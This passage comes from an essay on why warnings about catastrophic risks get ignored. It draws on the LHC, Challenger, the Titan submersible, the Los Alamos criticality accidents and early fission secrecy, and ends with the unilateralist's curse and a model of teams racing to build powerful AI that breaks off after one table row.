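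Ord and colleagues then worked backwards from a tolerable level of risk for the LHC. If society would tolerate at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the chance of a flawed safety argument were only one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume this without further argument, and concluded that the safety report should not be treated as final.

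That last quantity, P(X | not A), is hard to estimate. A failed proof of safety doesn't prove danger, so it is roughly the probability one would have assigned without the report. A physicist who gave each of the four strangelet conditions a one in a hundred chance, and treated them as independent, would start at one in 100 million before considering the argument from the Moon. If that argument had a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, the result would be one in 100 billion, or 0.06 expected deaths among six billion people. These numbers are invented, like the one in a thousand above. The formula is sound, but the conclusion depends on a figure about which Ord and colleagues admit that "we really have very little idea".

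They also respond to the objection that their reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil is harmless. Neither dropping the pencil nor holding on to it has a plausible way of ending the world, so both seem equally likely to do so and the two risks cancel. The correction matters when L is so large that the stopping threshold is tiny. For an ordinary hazard, it might only raise a 10% risk to 10.001%.

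They suggest using independent arguments, for the same reason that ten independent warnings are stronger evidence than one warning with ten signatures. A second safety argument helps if it would still hold when the first failed, as the evidence from dense stars would if black holes turned out not to evaporate. They also recommend having one team try to demonstrate the danger and another assess it neutrally. Kent wanted an acceptable level of risk agreed before anyone proposed an experiment, so that the people running it could not choose a standard it happened to meet.

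### Most stops will look unnecessary

Decision-makers who stop at the right level of risk will often stop projects that would have been safe. In the worked example, the director is right to halt the project after two warnings, even though there is an 86% chance that it is safe. Similarly, a warning may have been worth heeding when it was given even if experts later scale it back, as they did with early fears about recombinant DNA.

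Researchers who looked for false alarms found surprisingly few. *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) accepted as real only four of the 88 alleged false alarms that Hansen and Tickner later wrote up. A case counted only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the activity did not pose that risk.

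The four were the 1976 American vaccination campaign against swine flu, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on irradiated food, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned, which it did not. About a third of the 88 cases were real risks, and the science was still unsettled in another third. The rest included alarms that never led to regulation and cases where critics had looked at only one of several dangers.

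The 88 cases were accusations of needless precaution, so four out of 88 does not measure how often precaution proves mistaken. Nobody knows how many precautionary rules there were in total, or how many needless ones escaped criticism. The definition of a false alarm also keeps the number low because it excludes unsettled cases, however weak the evidence of harm.

In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) objected that the researchers had labelled many highly uncertain risks as "real". He wrote that they had treated deliberately cautious upper limits as true values and statistical associations as known causes. Such criteria can classify a nonexistent risk as real, which would explain why the researchers found so few false alarms.

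Hansen and Tickner's treatment of acid rain suggests a further problem: a risk can be real and still too small to justify what a rule costs. Critics had claimed that acid rain posed little or no threat to American forests. A government programme found no known harm to most forest ecosystems but real damage to some sensitive ones, especially high-altitude spruce and fir, so Hansen and Tickner classed the case as a real risk. That classification is fair, but their study did not compare the expected harm (p × L) with the cost of preventing it (B).

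One can attempt the comparison for swine flu. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a new strain resembling the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and one died. President Ford committed $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. The previous two flu pandemics had cost the United States $7 billion and $3.9 billion. If the vaccine could have prevented losses on that scale, the campaign was worth its price if the chance of a pandemic exceeded about 2 to 3.5%. Experts had reason to think the chance was higher, because they believed that every previous new flu strain had caused a major epidemic.

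The epidemic never came, but that alone does not make the decision wrong. However, the calculation leaves out the vaccine's own risks, and the campaign caused some deaths. One adviser had proposed making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer. Others rejected the proposal because distribution would take too long, and the official record contains no real discussion of it. If distribution could have been fast enough, storing the vaccine would have kept most of the protection without injecting 40 million people against a disease that did not spread.

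False alarms that never lead to regulation can also do harm. In 1998 a study of 12 children suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism. Health agencies kept recommending the vaccine and large studies found no link, but vaccination rates in Britain fell. The 88-case study does not count this false alarm as a false positive because no regulator acted.

False alarms may also weaken later warnings. If reviewers begin to warn about 40% of safe projects instead of 20%, the likelihood ratio drops from 4 to 2, and the director needs three warnings where two used to be enough. It is sensible to give such reviewers' warnings less weight, but people may go further and ignore them altogether.

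Most tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, so researchers can test whether false alarms make people less likely to act on later warnings. The results conflict. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues surveyed residents of southeastern states and found that a county's false-alarm rate did not predict whether they said they took shelter. Casualties are a more objective measure than self-reports, but they also depend on housing and on where the storm hits. Taking shelter takes perhaps half an hour, so households may tolerate many false alarms about tornadoes, while people at a laboratory that has lost two years to a false alarm may be less tolerant.

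## How warnings fail inside an organisation

The laboratory director in the worked example heard every warning herself and made the decision. But in a large organisation, the person who notices a danger is often several levels below the person who can stop the work. Any manager in between can soften the warning, or decide that someone has already dealt with it. People who fully control their own work also ignore warnings, though their reasons have more to do with habit and pride.

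Both problems appear in the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, the loss of the submersible Titan in 2023, and some hand-operated nuclear experiments at Los Alamos in 1945 and 1946. All three cases ended in deaths, so they can't show how often warnings fail. Challenger is the best documented, because the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* includes long extracts of testimony from the people who argued about whether to launch.

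### Boisjoly's memo

Each space shuttle took off with two solid-fuel boosters, which the contractor Morton Thiokol built in segments. Two rubber O-rings at each joint between segments kept the hot gas in. The second ring was supposed to hold if the first one leaked, but in December 1982 NASA, the US space agency, classified the joint as having no back-up, meaning that a single failure could destroy the shuttle.

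In June 1985 Thiokol took apart a booster that had flown in April. In the nozzle joint, the first ring had never sealed, and gas had started to eat into the second. On 31 July Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, wrote to Robert Lund, the company's vice-president for engineering. He warned that if the same thing happened in a joint between segments, it would be a "jump ball" whether the joint held, and people would die if it did not. He asked for a team to work on the problem full time.

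The memo reached a senior manager, Lund, who took it seriously and announced a task force on 20 August. But the day before, managers from Thiokol and NASA had briefed NASA headquarters on every known case of damage to the rings and concluded that it was safe to keep flying while the work went on. The task force let managers respond to the warning without stopping flights.

On 1 October Robert Ebeling, another Thiokol manager, began a report with "HELP!" and complained that only eight to ten engineers were committed to work on the seals. He came to believe that Thiokol should ship no more motors until it had fixed them. When the commission asked whether he had said so, he answered, "Unfortunately, not to the right people."

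In December 1985 Thiokol asked NASA to close the booster O-ring problem in its tracking system, although nobody had solved it. Brian Russell, the engineer who drafted the request, told the Rogers Commission he did so "because I was asked to do it". NASA's records listed the problem as closed on 23 January 1986, five days before Challenger's launch. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, later called that entry an error.

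### How damage became acceptable

The designers of the space shuttle's booster rockets expected no erosion of the O-rings that sealed the joints. On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, hot gas eroded one ring to a depth of 0.053 inches, and the reviewers for the next flight did not discuss it. After more damage in 1984, engineers calculated that erosion could never exceed 0.090 inches. They also found that a ring still sealed with 0.095 inches cut away. NASA accepted the damage because of that margin of about 5%.

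The O-ring that Thiokol examined in June 1985 had eroded by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum. Mulloy imposed a launch constraint, which was meant to hold up flights until someone fixed the problem or justified flying with it. He then waived it for six flights in a row and again for Challenger's final flight.

Each of these steps had a technical argument behind it. Engineers blamed the worst damage on a leak test, because the putty in the joint could hide a bad seal if the test pressure was too low. NASA therefore raised the pressure, but higher pressure also blew holes in the putty, which let hot gas reach the rings. After an earlier increase, the share of flights with damage in the nozzle joint had risen from 12% to 56%, and after the next one it reached 88%. Thiokol and NASA knew this and accepted it so that they could be sure the rings were in place.

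In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan named this process the normalisation of deviance. People notice that a part is not behaving as its design requires. They find an explanation and carry on, and no accident follows. They then come to consider the fault normal, and compare the next fault with it instead of with the original design.

On Vaughan's account, the managers followed their procedures and sincerely thought the risk was acceptable. A more familiar account is that they knew the launch was dangerous and risked seven lives to protect the schedule. The remedy depends on which account is right. The threat of punishment might deter managers who knowingly take a dangerous risk, but it does little to deter those who think the risk is acceptable. They need a limit that nobody can relax after a shuttle happens to return safely with damage, or a colleague who has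 not spent years getting used to that damage.

For the years before the launch, the documents mostly support Vaughan. Managers wrote in review after review that the damage was acceptable, and the commission found no sign that those in charge of the boosters considered it critical. A manager who was secretly gambling would also probably not have imposed a launch constraint on his own project. But Mulloy's constraint and his waivers never appeared in the briefings for his superiors, and the commission was troubled that his managers tended to keep serious problems to themselves.

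Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, compared the flights to Russian roulette, describing the same drift that Vaughan did, in which each safe return became a reason to lower the standard. That reasoning was dangerous, and the safe returns were weak evidence for it. Challenger was lost on the programme's 25th flight. Even if every flight had a 5% chance of disaster, the first 24 would all return safely about 29% of the time.

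### The night before the launch

On the afternoon of 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature at launch the next morning would be about 26°F (−3°C). The coldest previous launch had been a year earlier, with the rings at an estimated 53°F (12°C). On that flight, gas had got past the first ring in two joints and blackened the grease behind it. Boisjoly suspected that cold rubber was too stiff to seal in time. In a bench test, a ring had lost contact with the metal for 2.4 seconds at 75°F, but at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes.

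Thiokol and NASA discussed the problem by telephone from 8.45 that evening. Lund recommended against launching with the rings below 53°F, and Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, said he could not recommend a launch against his engineers' advice. At that point the warning had worked. Then George Hardy, a senior engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, said he was appalled at the recommendation but would not launch over Thiokol's objection. Mulloy rejected the engineers' reasoning and complained that they were inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without such a rule, and that it might force NASA to wait until April.

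Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately with his colleagues, and they took about thirty. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, went through their sketches and photographs again until they could see that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund, Kilminster and one other manager then made the decision without the engineers. At about 11 pm Kilminster told NASA that Thiokol now recommended launching. Challenger broke up 73 seconds into its flight, and all seven people on board died.

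Lund told the commission why he had changed his mind. Contractors normally had to show NASA that their equipment was ready to fly. That night, he said, he and his colleagues had found themselves trying to prove that it would fail, and "we couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work". Boisjoly, who had opposed Lund's decision, described the same reversal of the burden of proof.

This shift in the burden of proof mattered because the evidence was inconclusive. The engineers had alarming results from one cold flight, but gas had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F, and several ground tests just below 53°F had gone well. When NASA asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he could not. That uncertainty would normally have kept the shuttle on the ground, but under the rule Lund described it counted in favour of launching.

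Some of those present disputed that the burden of proof had shifted. Robison, Hoeker and Young (2002), with Boisjoly as a co-author, quote Russell, who said the discussion felt much like an ordinary readiness review, and Hardy, who thought nobody in their right mind would knowingly accept extra risk to save a few hours. Hardy may have been sincere, but he assumed that the managers could see the extra risk. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, argued that night that nobody had shown the motor to be safe below 40°F. Mulloy answered that this limit applied to the average temperature of the fuel, which was 55°F. McDonald called that reading asinine, because so much fuel would hardly cool even if the rings froze.

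The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. Mason denied that Marshall's remarks had affected him much. If the commission is right, the final decision was closer to a knowing gamble than the earlier ones, even if years of normalisation had made it easier.

### What the earlier flights could have told them

Nobody at NASA or Thiokol had compared damage with temperature across all the earlier flights. The commission made this comparison for the joints between segments and found damage on all four flights with ring temperatures of 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been about one in 300.

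A plot of only the seven damaged flights does not show the pattern, because they are scattered between 53°F and 75°F, with the worst damage at the cold end but some at the warm end too. Adding the undamaged flights makes the pattern visible, because all of them were warm.

In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley used the record to estimate the danger. They fitted a logistic regression, a model in which the logarithm of the odds of damage changes by a fixed amount with each degree:

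log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × temperature

Here p is the probability of damage to a ring, and a and b are estimated from the data. They then estimated how likely damage was to lead to disaster. At 31°F, the temperature at the launch, they put the chance of a catastrophic joint failure at 13% or more. Waiting until it was 60°F would have cut that to around 2%. The 13% figure is rough, because 31°F is 22 degrees colder than any earlier flight, and the model may not hold that far outside its data.

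Even so, the estimate shows how unreasonable it was to demand proof of failure. Even a perfect analysis might have put the chance of failure at only 13%. That would not have proved that the motor would fail, but it was far too high a risk to take to avoid a short delay. Early that evening, Thiokol had thought that NASA should wait until noon or the afternoon. A permanent limit of 53°F would have been more disruptive, as Mulloy said, but nobody had to decide on one that night.

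It is less clear whether a misleading plot affected the decision. According to the introduction to the statisticians' paper, which Cherry reprints in *Challenger*, a plot of the seven damaged flights played an important role in the discussion. Robison and colleagues reply that the engineers had O-ring temperatures for only two flights. Boisjoly had requested launch temperatures and much other information in September 1985 but received none of it.

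Boisjoly had a reputation to defend, but figures from Edward Tufte, an expert on displaying data, support him. Tufte blamed the engineers for not drawing the right graph. Yet by his count, 92% of the temperature data was missing from their charts, which leaves two flights out of 24. The engineers could hardly have plotted seven flights from those charts. The more serious mistake was probably the earlier failure to collect the temperatures, which the engineers couldn't correct in an evening.

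### What the launch officials never heard

The people with the final say over the launch did not know that Thiokol had advised against it. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, told the Rogers Commission that he chose not to take the matter higher. Late that night he and Mulloy telephoned Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, because rough seas might prevent ships from recovering the boosters' parachutes. They did not mention the seals. Mulloy later said that the seals were a matter for his own level of management and that the discussion with Thiokol had resolved it.

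William Lucas, the director of Marshall, asked about the seals at five the next morning. He heard that some people at Thiokol had raised a concern but that everyone now agreed there was no problem. He did not pass this on, because he was outside the chain of officials who approved launches.

Warnings can be filtered out in this way without anyone lying. Reinartz and Mulloy accurately reported the outcome of the argument, but Lucas could not tell from it how many engineers still disagreed. A similar loss had occurred a year earlier. In February 1985, Mulloy gave one review an 18-page analysis that mentioned low temperature as a cause of leaks, but the version for the top-level review was one page long and did not mention temperature.

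Gene Thomas, the launch director, told the commission that he would not have launched at that temperature had he known, though that is easy to say in hindsight. Headquarters had heard the history of damage to the rings the previous August, in a briefing the commission thought detailed enough to require a repair before the next flight, but the flights continued. Filtering may therefore explain why Challenger flew on 28 January, but not why shuttles were still flying with that joint.

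### The man who could say no

OceanGate, which Stockton Rush co-founded in 2009, took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic in a carbon-fibre submersible called Titan. The If Anyone Builds It page *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?* describes the warnings the company received. The page is campaign material that uses Titan as a parallel for AI companies, but official findings support its main points.

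In January 2018 David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, told senior managers that the design of the company's submersible was unsafe. He warned that repeated trips to high pressure could damage the hull, and that sensors would not be enough protection because the hull could fail within milliseconds. He refused to authorise tests with people on board until someone had scanned the hull for flaws. Unlike Boisjoly, Lochridge apparently had the authority to stop the work, but OceanGate fired him after he used it. Two months later, industry experts and oceanographers wrote to OceanGate that its experiments could end in disaster, but they had no power to stop the company.

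The company relied on acoustic sensors and strain gauges. It accepted that the hull might fail one day, but held that the instruments would show the problem first. This approach had some basis, since engineers monitor many structures for damage. But it works only if the signs come early enough, someone has decided which readings require stopping, and that person can enforce the decision.

On 15 July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang as Titan was coming up, and the instruments then recorded a permanent change in the strain on the hull. OceanGate made several more deep dives, which went well. On 18 June 2023 Titan imploded, killing Rush and the four others on board.

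Lochridge had feared that there would be no time to react, but Titan imploded 11 months after the bang, and the company kept diving in the meantime. The company did not need a theory of carbon-fibre hulls to take Titan out of service after an unexplained bang and inspect it, and Lochridge had asked for that kind of inspection more than four years earlier. *If Anyone Builds It* is therefore only partly right to blame the lack of a mature theory, without which nobody knew what the readings meant. The successful dives after the bang may also have reassured people, as safe flights did at NASA, though the evidence for that is much thinner.

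According to PortNews, the US Coast Guard's August 2025 investigation report on the loss of the Titan submersible found that OceanGate had suppressed safety concerns, bypassed its own procedures and failed to investigate structural anomalies from earlier dives. The report called the loss preventable and attributed it mainly to inadequate design, certification, maintenance and inspection. *Titan submersible implosion final report critical of CEO's inadequate oversight* (Deliso, 2025) reports that Rush, the company's CEO, had received repeated warnings about the danger. Former employees told a public hearing that the company silenced critics and routinely put profits ahead of safety (Michigan Public, 2025).

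The order of events in 2018 does not prove that OceanGate dismissed Lochridge for his warning, since an employer can have several reasons for a dismissal, but the board's findings and the other employees' testimony make it much more likely. Whatever legal protection he had did not keep him in his job. His dismissal removed the person who was refusing to approve the tests and gave his colleagues a good reason to keep quiet about their own doubts.

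### Slotin's screwdriver

At Los Alamos, physicists measured how close a lump of plutonium was to criticality, the point at which a nuclear chain reaction sustains itself, by moving neutron-reflecting material gradually closer to it by hand. In August 1945 Harry Daghlian dropped a block of the reflecting material, tungsten carbide, during one of these experiments. The plutonium briefly went critical, and the radiation killed him within a month.

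His colleague Louis Slotin saw him die and kept doing similar work with the same plutonium. Slotin lowered a beryllium shell over it and held the gap open with a screwdriver instead of using the spacers that kept the shell from closing. Enrico Fermi reportedly told him he would be "dead within a year" if he went on like that, according to APS News' *This Month in Physics History* (2014). On 21 May 1946, the screwdriver slipped while six people watched, and Slotin died nine days later.

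Fermi was among the most respected physicists alive, and he gave this warning directly to Slotin, who held the screwdriver. No manager filtered it. Slotin was risking his own life, as Rush did when he boarded Titan. Both men must have thought the danger was much smaller than their critics did.

The obvious explanation for Slotin's behaviour is that he trusted his own skill, having done the experiment several times without a slip. APS News describes him as a daredevil who wore cowboy boots and told war stories that his brother later denied. Such anecdotes tend to grow after a famous death, and his decision to do without the spacers is better evidence of his attitude to risk. Each success would have made him both trust his skill more and get used to the danger, so it is hard to separate the two.

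Los Alamos stopped all criticality experiments after Slotin's death. The New Yorker's *The Demon Core and the Strange Death of Louis Slotin* (2016) mentions a memo written soon afterwards that proposed remote control. One of the survivors later designed the remote-control equipment, which kept researchers at least a quarter of a mile away, according to Hackaday's *Screwdrivers and Nuclear Safety* (2023).

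The New Yorker attributes the earlier risk-taking to the urgency of the war, when researchers needed to modify their assemblies quickly. That explains why the hand methods began but not why they continued, since Japan had announced its surrender shortly before Daghlian's accident. A safer method need not have been slow or expensive. Damn Interesting points out that Slotin could have raised the shell from below on a lever, so that it would have fallen away from the plutonium if he slipped. It also reports that the spacers he left out were introduced in response to Daghlian's death. If so, the first accident did change the procedure, but the spacers, unlike working from a quarter of a mile away, protected only people who chose to use them.

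### Money already spent

The three cases contain surprisingly little evidence that organisations ignored warnings because of sunk costs, although people often suspect this. Sunk costs are money or effort that an organisation has already spent and cannot get back. They are no reason to continue, because they are the same whatever the organisation decides.

The closest thing to evidence that sunk costs mattered is a footnote in Robison and colleagues. Thiokol had unused boosters in August 1985, and Robison and colleagues suggest that the thought of wasting them may have influenced NASA's decision to keep flying, though they cite no testimony for this. They also report that waiting for a new joint would have stopped flights for two years, but that delay was still in the future, so NASA was right to weigh it against the danger. OceanGate's former employees complained about profits, which are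 not sunk costs either, and Slotin had hardly any equipment to waste.

An earlier decision can bind people even when no money is involved. According to Robison and colleagues, Thiokol's engineers believed that no shuttle should fly until someone had found the cause of the leaks and fixed it. They had made that argument in August and lost, so on the night of 27 January they did not feel able to make it again. They argued instead that it would be too cold for this launch, which was harder to support with the data they had. Mulloy and Hardy could then point to the leak at 75°F as evidence against the temperature argument, although it was also evidence that the joint was unsafe in any weather.

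## Rivals and the argument that someone else will do it

As in the locust-spray example, a developer can believe a warning and still carry on because a rival would cause the same harm anyway. If the rival thinks the same, both continue, although each would prefer that neither did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. More evidence of danger does not resolve it, because both developers already believe the warning.

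Physicists working on nuclear weapons faced this problem several times between 1939 and 1950. Historians now know much of what the physicists' rivals were doing, so they can check whether the physicists' fears were right.

### The fission papers

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had been thinking about nuclear chain reactions since 1933. In January 1939 he heard in New York that uranium nuclei split when neutrons hit them, a process called fission. If each split released more than one new neutron, a chain reaction might follow, and perhaps a bomb. On 2 February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a group in Paris, about possibly not publishing such results. The surviving letters between them show that this first warning was tentative. Szilard wrote that American physicists had not made a decision and that he would cable if they did.

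Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* that Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, had answered Szilard's call for secrecy with "Nuts!" Two days after Szilard's letter, Fermi wrote to Joliot that he too was studying fission, but did not mention secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, and in March the French group published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

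Fermi and Szilard had found the same at Columbia. Szilard and Edward Teller wanted to withhold the result, and Fermi, though he disliked the idea, agreed to follow the majority. On 31 March their friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, which would establish who made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists promised support, as did a group in Washington that was also working on fission.

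Joliot's group replied that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, because an American news service had already reported the Washington group's work. This was a misunderstanding, since the Washington group had seen only a few delayed neutrons, which could not sustain a chain reaction. Szilard explained this by cable, but Joliot still decided to publish, and on 7 April his group sent off an estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5).

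The French mainly feared that rivals would publish first and leave them struggling to raise money for nuclear power. Weart found that only one other group, at Columbia, was doing a similar experiment, and it was holding back its papers. The fear was therefore wrong, but it was understandable because the appeal came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group, and Fermi's letter had suggested that every nuclear laboratory was working on fission. The French also doubted that private copies would stay out of Germany, where scientists already knew about fission. That was a better objection, but the publication still made a difference. After it appeared, George Thomson decided to warn the British government, and German scientists wrote to two of their ministries.

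On 19 April Joliot told Szilard that he accepted an agreement in principle, but that it would be effective only if it covered every laboratory able to work on the question. Nobody could have met that condition, because the plan was meant to keep the results from Germany.

Although Szilard had tried harder than any other physicist to slow the research, he then helped to start the American programme because he feared a German bomb more than an American one. He and Albert Einstein alerted the American government to the possibility of a bomb, which led it to set up a uranium committee.

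Secrecy came a year later. After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans continued. In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published a step on the way to plutonium, and scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at Wisconsin, persuaded journal editors to send fission papers to his committee before printing them. Papers that the committee held back would eventually be published with their original date, so scientists would lose less by waiting. With the German army defeating France, Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. Within weeks Breit's committee controlled what Americans published on fission, with no government involvement.

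### Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in England, also realised in 1939 that fission might make a bomb possible, and at first he decided to tell nobody. He changed his mind when war broke out because he feared that German scientists were working on a bomb. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, say that he triggered the British bomb project by confiding in colleagues. This overstates his role, since Thomson had begun experiments and decided to warn the government months earlier.

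Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build an atomic bomb, in 1944 because he thought the Allies needed one to deter Hitler from using his. Late that year he learned that the Germans had given up their bomb project long before, and he went back to England. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist to leave on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would not succeed. The fear of a German bomb had been reasonable in 1939, but it was out of date by the time Rotblat arrived at Los Alamos.

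Rotblat's colleagues also knew what the weapon would do, and almost all of them stayed. Rotblat believed that some wanted to find out whether the theory was right, some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some agreed with him but feared for their careers (Underwood, 2009, *Joseph Rotblat*). According to the CERN Courier, Richard Feynman later said that in the race against time he had forgotten to think about why he joined. Of these reasons, only the hope of shortening the war was an argument for continuing, and it was unrelated to a rival's bomb.

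The authorities had meanwhile found another rival in the Soviet Union. Nuclear Museum's *Manhattan Project Spotlight* includes Rotblat's story that in March 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. The story relies on Rotblat's memory, and *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) reports that his papers contradict parts of his account of Los Alamos. Officials nearly stopped him from leaving and told him not to discuss his reasons, according to Digital Commonwealth's summary of an interview with him. If so, his colleagues had little chance to learn from his example. The project completed the bomb without him, as anyone who thought him replaceable would have predicted.

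### The Franck Report and the hydrogen bomb

Scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory had largely finished their main work by 1945 and had time to think about what would follow. That June, a committee under the physicist James Franck sent a report to Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, urging the government to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place before using it on a city. The committee treated the prospect of rivals as a reason for restraint. It expected other countries to catch up within a few years whatever the United States kept secret, and feared that a surprise attack would ruin the chance of an agreement to control the weapon.

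Four scientific advisers, including Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer, told the government that they could not propose a demonstration likely to end the war. In July Szilard organised a petition to President Truman. Teller wanted to help, but Oppenheimer talked him out of it. According to the Nuclear Museum, Groves and the military did all they could to keep the petition from reaching Truman. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August without holding a demonstration first.

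The committee was right about the Soviet Union, which tested its own bomb in August 1949. It is much less certain that a demonstration would have prevented an arms race. Stalin already had a bomb programme, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites Toby Ord's work on how Soviet spies had defeated the Manhattan Project's security.

The Soviet test led American officials to consider a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. In October 1949 the General Advisory Committee, a group of scientists led by Oppenheimer that advised the Atomic Energy Commission, recommended against it. Most members thought the United States should never build the weapon. Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted the United States to invite other countries to join it in pledging not to build one, and thought instruments would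 probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge.

Truman ordered the work to go ahead on 31 January 1950, largely because he and his advisers feared that the Soviet Union would get the weapon first. Soviet scientists were already working on a hydrogen bomb. In 1953 they tested a device that used fusion, and in 1955 they tested a more advanced design. But the committee had considered this possibility, and its majority argued that American restraint would still be safe because the United States could answer a Soviet hydrogen bomb attack with its many atomic bombs. Stalin probably would not have stopped just because the Americans did. Nobody offered him a pledge that both sides could check, so it is unknown whether he would have accepted one.

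### The unilateralist's curse

Joliot could publish the neutron results even if everyone else objected. Bostrom and colleagues call the general problem the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, the one with the most optimistic judgement decides for all of them.

Ten laboratories consider an experiment that is in fact too dangerous to run. Each judges it independently and has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9 to the tenth power, or 35%, so there is a 65% chance that at least one goes ahead. For n laboratories that each have a probability p of making this mistake:

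P(at least one goes ahead) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

To bring the combined risk back down to 10%, each laboratory would have to cut its own chance of error to about 1%.

Bostrom and colleagues' model produces this result even though everyone in it cares only about the common good and is as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic. The pessimistic errors have no effect, because a laboratory that wrongly stays out cannot stop the others. When everyone must take part, it is the pessimistic errors that matter. For example, a treaty that needs ten signatures fails if one country is too pessimistic about it.

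The 65% figure assumes that the laboratories make mistakes independently. If all ten relied on the same flawed safety report, the risk would stay at 10%. Real cases will often lie between the two.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone. The simplest way to apply it is to share data and discuss it, though that may not produce agreement, and sharing the data may itself be the dangerous act. A laboratory can also correct its own judgement by asking, before it goes ahead, what it means that nobody else has done so. In one version of the model, a laboratory with three equally capable rivals should act only if its estimate of the project's value is at least one standard deviation above zero, not merely positive.

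The remaining option is to leave the decision to the group, as Fermi did when he agreed to withhold the Columbia papers. If the ten laboratories voted and obeyed the majority, at least six would have to make the same mistake before anyone ran the experiment. If their errors were independent, the chance of that would be about one in 7,000. Outvoted laboratories could still say publicly that the majority was wrong.

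Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that a vote among those able to carry out a project may leave out people who never acquired the means because they thought it was dangerous. A vote at Los Alamos in early 1945 would not have included Rotblat, who had already left.

A more basic objection is that lone dissenters have often been right. Bostrom and colleagues raise it themselves, citing the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War even though most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* adds the examples of Ignaz Semmelweis, who made doctors wash their hands, and Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape slavery. It argues that fear of punishment and conformity already hold people back too much, and that anyone who wants to stop a project should point to a specific harm.

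Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures. Thomas Austin released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859 because he thought they could do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Tubman is also a weak counterexample, because her conflict with slaveholders was not a disagreement among people who all wanted to serve the common good. But individual examples do not show whether successes or failures are more common.

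Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks institutions often deal with the problem already. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later trials exist to catch such dangers. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. His example of a rare disaster is an accident or attack involving a flu virus that researchers have made more dangerous. Reviewers in the field may handle ordinary laboratory risks well but have little experience of a risk like that.

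### When rivals race

The unilateralist's curse can arise even when nobody is trying to win a race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that are trying to win. It describes a race to build the first powerful AI, but the model also fits other technologies where finishing first brings a large advantage.

Each of n teams has a skill level, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its project then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Enmity between the teams, e, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind if another succeeds, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

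All the teams understand the danger perfectly. They still cut precautions until further cuts would cost them more in risk than they gained in their chance of winning. If no team knows its own skill or anyone else's, the probability of disaster is:

1 − μ / (e × n), or zero if μ is at least e × n

More teams and more enmity therefore make a disaster likelier, while a larger μ makes it less likely, because skill then matters more than cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues also derived formulas for teams that know only their own skill and for teams that know everyone's. With μ set at 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

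| Teams | Enmity (e) | Teams know nobody's skill | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
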